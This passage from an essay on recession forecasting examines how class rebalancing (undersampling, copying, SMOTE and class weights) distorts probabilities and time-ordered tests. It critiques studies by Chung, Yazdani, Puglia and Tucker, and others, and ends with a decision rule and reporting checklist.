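In some fields, it makes sense to collect a balanced sample. If a disease affects one person in 1,000, finding 200 patients by random sampling would mean examining about 200,000 people. So medical researchers often run a case-control study instead, in which they choose how many patients and healthy people to recruit, such as 200 of each.

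Logistic regression can still estimate the effects of risk factors from such a sample. Only its intercept, which sets the general level of risk, is wrong, and the researchers can correct it by subtracting

ln[((1 − τ) / τ) × (s / (1 − s))]

where τ is the share of cases in the population and s is their share in the sample. Here that is ln 999, or 6.9, which turns a 50% risk in the sample into 0.1% in the population. In 2001 the political scientists Gary King and Langche Zeng recommended the same approach for rare events such as wars: collect all the events and a fraction of the non-events, then correct the model.

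When a recession record includes every month, s equals τ, so the correction is ln 1, which is zero. Dropping months also saves no money, since 700 months of public data cost no more to download than 200.

Forecasters nevertheless cite this literature as a reason to reweight full records. *Real-time Prediction of the Great Recession and the Covid-19 Recession* (Chung, 2023) cites King and Zeng's finding that class imbalance biases the intercept, and adopts weighted logistic regression, which Charles Manski and Steven Lerman proposed in 1977. Their weights are τ/s for events and (1 − τ)/(1 − s) for non-events, where τ is the share of events in the population and s is their share in the sample. The weights correct for a difference between these shares. On a representative sample both weights equal 1, so weighting has no effect.

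Chung argues that the true population share of recession months is unknown and gives the two classes equal total weight, which makes a representative sample less like the population. A forecaster who believed that the long-run share was 20%, and whose sample had 14%, would need to count each recession month only about 1.5 times as heavily as an expansion month, whereas equal class weights count it about six times as heavily.

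Chung's other concern, that the data have too few recession months for the number of variables, is better founded. By a rule of thumb from medical statistics, logistic regression coefficients become unreliable with fewer than ten events per variable, and Chung's data have between 2.6 and 3.9 recession months per variable. Weights don't solve this problem because they add no recession months. The shortage can be addressed by using fewer variables or a penalty that shrinks the coefficients.

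### What rebalancing does to a time series

Models learn to avoid false alarms by training on expansion months that look like recessions, and undersampling drops many of those months. In the running example, undersampling to 1:1 keeps only about 525 of the 3,425 expansion months that are false alarms at the 0.91% threshold.

Undersampling expansions can remove whole episodes. If a modeller keeps a random 15% of expansion months, the 26 months of yield-curve inversion from November 2022 to December 2024 shrink to about four, and a three-month scare has a 61% chance of disappearing. Averaging many models, each trained on a different random sample, brings the lost months back but doesn't restore the base rate of recessions.

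Copying recession months until they balance the expansion months keeps all the data but repeats the same few recessions. With 6.7 expansion months per recession month, the 16 months of the 1973–75 recession weigh as much as 107 expansion months, or nearly nine years of growth. Anything unusual about that recession, such as the oil shock that accompanied it, gains the same weight.

Copying recession months or giving them more weight also magnifies labelling errors. The NBER announced only in September 2010 that the recession had ended in June 2009, and until then real-time data like Chung's still labelled each new month a recession month. Just before the announcement, 14 of the 97 months labelled as recession in a record starting in 1967 were expansion months. Balancing the classes would have given each of those 14 months more than four times the weight of a correctly labelled expansion month.

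SMOTE creates synthetic recession months by blending real ones with their nearest neighbours. In a long recession, these neighbours are often adjacent months, so the synthetic months are nearly copies of real ones. A short recession has too few months to supply all the neighbours, so some must come from other recessions. The pandemic recession lasted two months, so at least four of the five neighbours of April 2020 belong to other recessions.

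Suppose SMOTE places a synthetic recession month halfway between April 2020, when unemployment was 14.7%, and June 2009, when it was 9.5%. The synthetic month would have 12.1% unemployment, a rate no actual U.S. recession month has had since 1945. Unemployment fell from about 13% to 11% between May and June 2020, but the NBER counts both months as expansion. The synthetic month would train the model to classify recovery months like these as recessions.

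Undersampling, copying and SMOTE also disturb the order of the months. This does little harm if the modeller calculates all lags and changes before resampling, because each row then keeps the values from its own history. If the modeller calculates them afterwards on undersampled data, the "previous" expansion month is on average six or seven months earlier, so a "one-month" change in unemployment covers about half a year. Models that learn from the sequence, such as recurrent neural networks or models that use last month's state to predict this month's, need the months in their original order.

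Class weighting leaves the order intact. It distorts probabilities as copying does, but it is the least harmful choice for a time series.

### Recession studies that rebalance

Some forecasters regard rebalancing as essential. Yazdani (2020), in *Machine Learning Prediction of Recessions*, argued that recessions need an "imbalanced-classification approach" because they are rare and have a high impact. Their rarity affects the probability a model should assign to them, while their impact affects how readily it should issue a warning, which forecasters can handle by setting the threshold.

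Yazdani undersampled the expansion months, trained six models on data up to 2006 and tested them on 2007 to 2019. The best was a random forest, with 95% recall, 69% precision and 94% accuracy. The usual benchmark, a probit regression, had 89% recall, 59% precision and 91% accuracy. The test period included only one recession, which lasted 19 months by Yazdani's count, so the scores imply that the forest caught 18 of those months with 8 false alarms and the probit caught 17 with 12. Yazdani reports no results for a model trained on the original class mix and no measure of calibration.

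In the follow-up, *Machine Learning and Deep Sequence Models for US Recession Prediction*, Yazdani (2026) resampled for the usual reason, that classifiers trained to maximise accuracy rarely predict a recession. Yazdani cut the training data from 722 months to 188, half of them recession months. For an LSTM and a transformer, Yazdani used class weights instead, because these neural networks learn from the order of the data.

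The tree-based models had ROC areas of at least 0.995 and precision-recall areas of at least 0.964 on a test period that mostly overlaps the training data. The test period runs from January 2007 to December 2024, and the training data run to March 2020. The training data therefore include 159 of the 216 test months and 19 of the 20 recession months in the test. April 2020 is the only recession month in the test that is not in the training data.

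Yazdani counted any predicted probability above 50% as a recession warning. At that threshold, the boosted trees (XGBoost) caught all 20 recession months but gave 21 false alarms, a precision of 49%. Yazdani also reports that the largest gap between recall and the false alarm rate at any threshold was 95.9 percentage points. With 20 recession months and 196 others, some other threshold must therefore have caught all 20 recession months with only eight false alarms. Using the test data to choose that threshold would be cheating, but 13 of the 21 false alarms came from fixing the threshold at 50%.

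The predicted probabilities are too high, as is usual after undersampling. Always forecasting 9.3%, the share of recession months in the test period, would give a Brier score of 0.084. Four of the nine models scored worse, including the probit at 0.112, although their ROC areas were at least 0.95.

Yazdani describes the random forest's probabilities of 35% to 50% during 2022–24 as a sign of elevated risk. If undersampling multiplied the odds by the 6.7 that the formula gives, the corrected probabilities are 7% to 13%, no higher than the 13% share of recession months in the training data.

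The transformer has the best Brier score, 0.015, which Yazdani takes as evidence of good calibration. But it missed both recession months of 2020, so all 18 recession months it caught were from 2008–09, which were in its training data. Yazdani concludes that such models are better for estimating the probability of a recession than for declaring one. This is sensible advice, but it is a reason to train on the real class mix, or at least to correct the probabilities.

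The extra warnings reduced returns in a simulated investment strategy. An investor who moved from stocks to bonds whenever the penalised regression's recession probability exceeded 50% would have switched 44 times and earned 5.9% a year, compared with 8.2% from holding stocks throughout. Yazdani attributes this kind of loss to false alarms. An investor harmed by false alarms needs a higher threshold than balancing implies.

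### Comparisons with an unweighted model

Chung's study is more informative because it tests logistic regression with and without class weights, both with thresholds tuned on past data. It used 25 economic series as they stood at the time of each forecast and tested the models from November 2006 to October 2021, which included 20 recession months from two recessions. The table also shows a ridge regression that uses the class weights and penalizes large coefficients.

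| Months ahead | ROC area: plain, weighted, ridge | F1: plain, weighted, ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.853, 0.845, 0.923 | 0.56, 0.56, 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.671, 0.751, 0.931 | 0.36, 0.30, 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.524, 0.655, 0.927 | 0.27, 0.33, 0.63 |
| 6 | 0.628, 0.723, 0.907 | 0.22, 0.30, 0.57 |
| 12 | 0.735, 0.801, 0.816 | 0.38, 0.39, 0.42 |

Class weights did not help with the current month, but they raised the ROC area by 0.07 to 0.13 at every longer horizon. This gain is evidence for weighting, since moving the threshold cannot change the ROC area.

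The plain model was a weak baseline, though. Chung used several lags of each series, so the model for the current month had 100 coefficients to estimate from data that at first contained 65 recession months. At every horizon up to six months, adding a penalty helped much more than adding weights. Chung didn't test ridge regression without weights, so it is unclear whether weighting still helps once a penalty has reduced the overfitting. The study also didn't check calibration.

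In *Yield Spread Selection in Predicting Recession Probabilities* (2021), Choi, Ge and colleagues weighted the classes as a robustness check. They estimated logistic regressions on interest rates from 1961 to 1995 and tested them on 1996 to 2020. Their weights had the same effect as copying each recession month six times. For the spread between ten-year and three-month rates, the area under the ROC curve for forecasts twelve months ahead was 0.846 with and without weights. Weighting could hardly have changed this area, because a logistic regression on one variable ranks months by that variable whatever the weights are.

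The weights could have a larger effect when a learning method chose two interest rates and estimated a separate coefficient for each. At twelve months, the ROC area fell from 0.850 to 0.807 with the weights. Choi and colleagues also applied the weights when they calculated the likelihood of the test data, which is normally higher when the probabilities are more accurate. The weighted likelihood is higher for probabilities suited to an economy where recessions and expansions are equally common, so it doesn't measure how much the weights inflated the recession probabilities.

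The best theoretical case for weighting is that a simple model can't fit every part of the data well. Puglia and Tucker (2020), in *Machine Learning, the Treasury Yield Curve and Recession Forecasting*, note that a probit has to accept a poor fit in some regions to get a good fit in others. Weights can shift that trade-off in favour of the months that resemble recessions. In Choi and colleagues' model, weighting made the estimated effect of the ten-year spread about 20% stronger at the twelve-month horizon. If a probit or logistic regression described the economy exactly, weighting would only make the estimates noisier.

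More flexible methods may also benefit from weighting. *Recession Forecasting With Big Data* reports that boosted trees that weight errors on the two classes differently forecast American recessions better than ordinary boosted trees, both in the training data and outside it. This supports weighting to the extent that it improves how the model ranks months by recession risk, because a lower threshold could produce the rest of the gain.

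### Shuffled tests and time-ordered tests

A fair comparison between a model trained on rebalanced data and one trained on the original data also needs a test that keeps the months in order. Ordinary five-fold cross-validation shuffles the months before splitting them, so it can put March and May 1974 in the training set and April 1974 in the test set. A flexible model can then classify April correctly by memorising March and May.

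Puglia and Tucker, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, measured how much this matters. They had 558 months of data from 1972 onwards and the target was a recession within the next twelve months. They tested six learning methods on 106 combinations of up to nine indicators, once with shuffled folds and once in time order. Their time-ordered test worked like this:

1. Divide the record into seven business cycles, each starting with an expansion and ending with the recession that followed. The seventh was still in progress.
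2. Train on the first three cycles and test on the fourth.
3. Add the fourth cycle to the training data and test on the fifth, and continue in the same way to the seventh.
4. Average the four test scores.

The average accuracy of each method was:

| Method | Shuffled five-fold test | Time-ordered test |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (LightGBM) | 0.928 | 0.865 |
| Random forest | 0.926 | 0.854 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 0.925 | 0.863 |
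| Support vector machine | 0.921 | 0.854 |
| Neural network | 0.920 | 0.867 |
| Probit | 0.911 | 0.878 |

Every method scored lower when tested in time order than with shuffled folds, and the ranking changed. The probit rose from last to first, while the random forest fell from second to joint last. Shuffling overstated accuracy by 3 points for the probit and 7 for the random forest, so a researcher who relied on it would have chosen a flexible model partly for its ability to memorise.

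The evidence that the probit is better is weaker. For four of the eight sets of indicators that Puglia and Tucker examined most closely, the differences between the methods were not statistically significant. The test cycles contained only three recessions, and in the last cycle a rule that never predicted a recession would have been 100% accurate. The time-ordered procedure also shuffled months within each training set to choose the settings of the flexible methods. This may have favoured settings that overfit, putting these methods at a disadvantage to the probit, which has no such settings.

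Resampling before splitting the data makes the problem with shuffling worse, because it adds copies and blends of the test months to the training data. For example, *Classifier Comparison for Recession Prediction Using Imbalanced Financial Data* (Basu, 2025), a master's thesis, uses data on 210 quarters from 1967 to 2019, of which 31 were recession quarters. Basu used SMOTE to add 148 synthetic recession quarters, then randomly assigned 30% of the enlarged data to the test set. On average, about 44 of the 54 recession quarters in such a test set are synthetic, and many of those are interpolated between two real quarters that the model trained on.

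Basu also built a monthly dataset by drawing straight lines between quarterly figures, so the value for February depends on the figure for April, which a forecaster in February wouldn't have had. A random split hides this problem, and so does a time-ordered split unless the forecaster uses only figures available at the time.

In time-ordered testing, a short window may contain no recession. Yazdani (2026) tuned models on 24-month training blocks followed by three-month validation blocks, and during a ten-year expansion most such blocks contain only one class. Chung used 24-year windows, training on the first twelve years and validating on the next twelve, and moved the windows forward one year at a time. Twelve years was about the longest time from the start of one recession to the end of the next, so each half was likely to contain at least one recession.

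In a time-ordered test, too, any resampling or weighting should be done only within each training period, and the validation and test periods should keep the real proportion of recessions.

### A decision rule

A good starting point is the unaltered data, a model that produces probabilities, and a threshold tuned on past data to reflect the harm from missed recessions and false alarms. *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (2026), a study of 45 classification tasks, treats it as established that threshold tuning generally works. Among other evidence, it cites a test on 138 drug-discovery datasets in which tuning improved most classifiers.

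Whether to go further depends on the problem that remains:

| Remaining problem | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| The model ranks months well but rarely exceeds 50% | Lower the threshold and leave the data alone |
| The model has too many coefficients for the number of recessions | Drop variables or add a penalty |
| The software returns only labels, with no probabilities | Use class weights, chosen to reflect the relative harm of the two errors |
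| A flexible model learns almost nothing about recessions | Try class weights, then recalibrate |
| A simple model fits poorly in the months before recessions | Try a better model first, then class weights |
| The dataset is too large to train on in full | Undersample expansion cases, then correct the probabilities |
| Someone built the sample with a chosen class mix | Correct the probabilities to the population share |

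The problem of size rarely arises with monthly recession data. The table omits SMOTE because the evidence doesn't justify blending different recessions. A modeller who still wants to oversample should do so mildly, since Liu found that calibration worsened steadily as oversampling increased.

Weighting or resampling is worth keeping only if it improves how well the model ranks months by recession risk in a time-ordered test that covers several recessions, and if the gain doesn't come from just one of them. Even then, recalibration leaves fewer recessions to train on, since holding out two of the eight or nine on record removes about a quarter of them.

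A study that rebalances should report:

- the class mix before and after, and whether the modeller calculated lags and changes before resampling;
- the same model trained on the original data, with its threshold tuned on the same past data;
- both models' scores on later months with the real class mix, and how many separate recessions those months contain;
- the Brier score of each model beside that of always forecasting the historical recession share;
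- the probabilities before and after any correction, compared with how often recessions actually followed.
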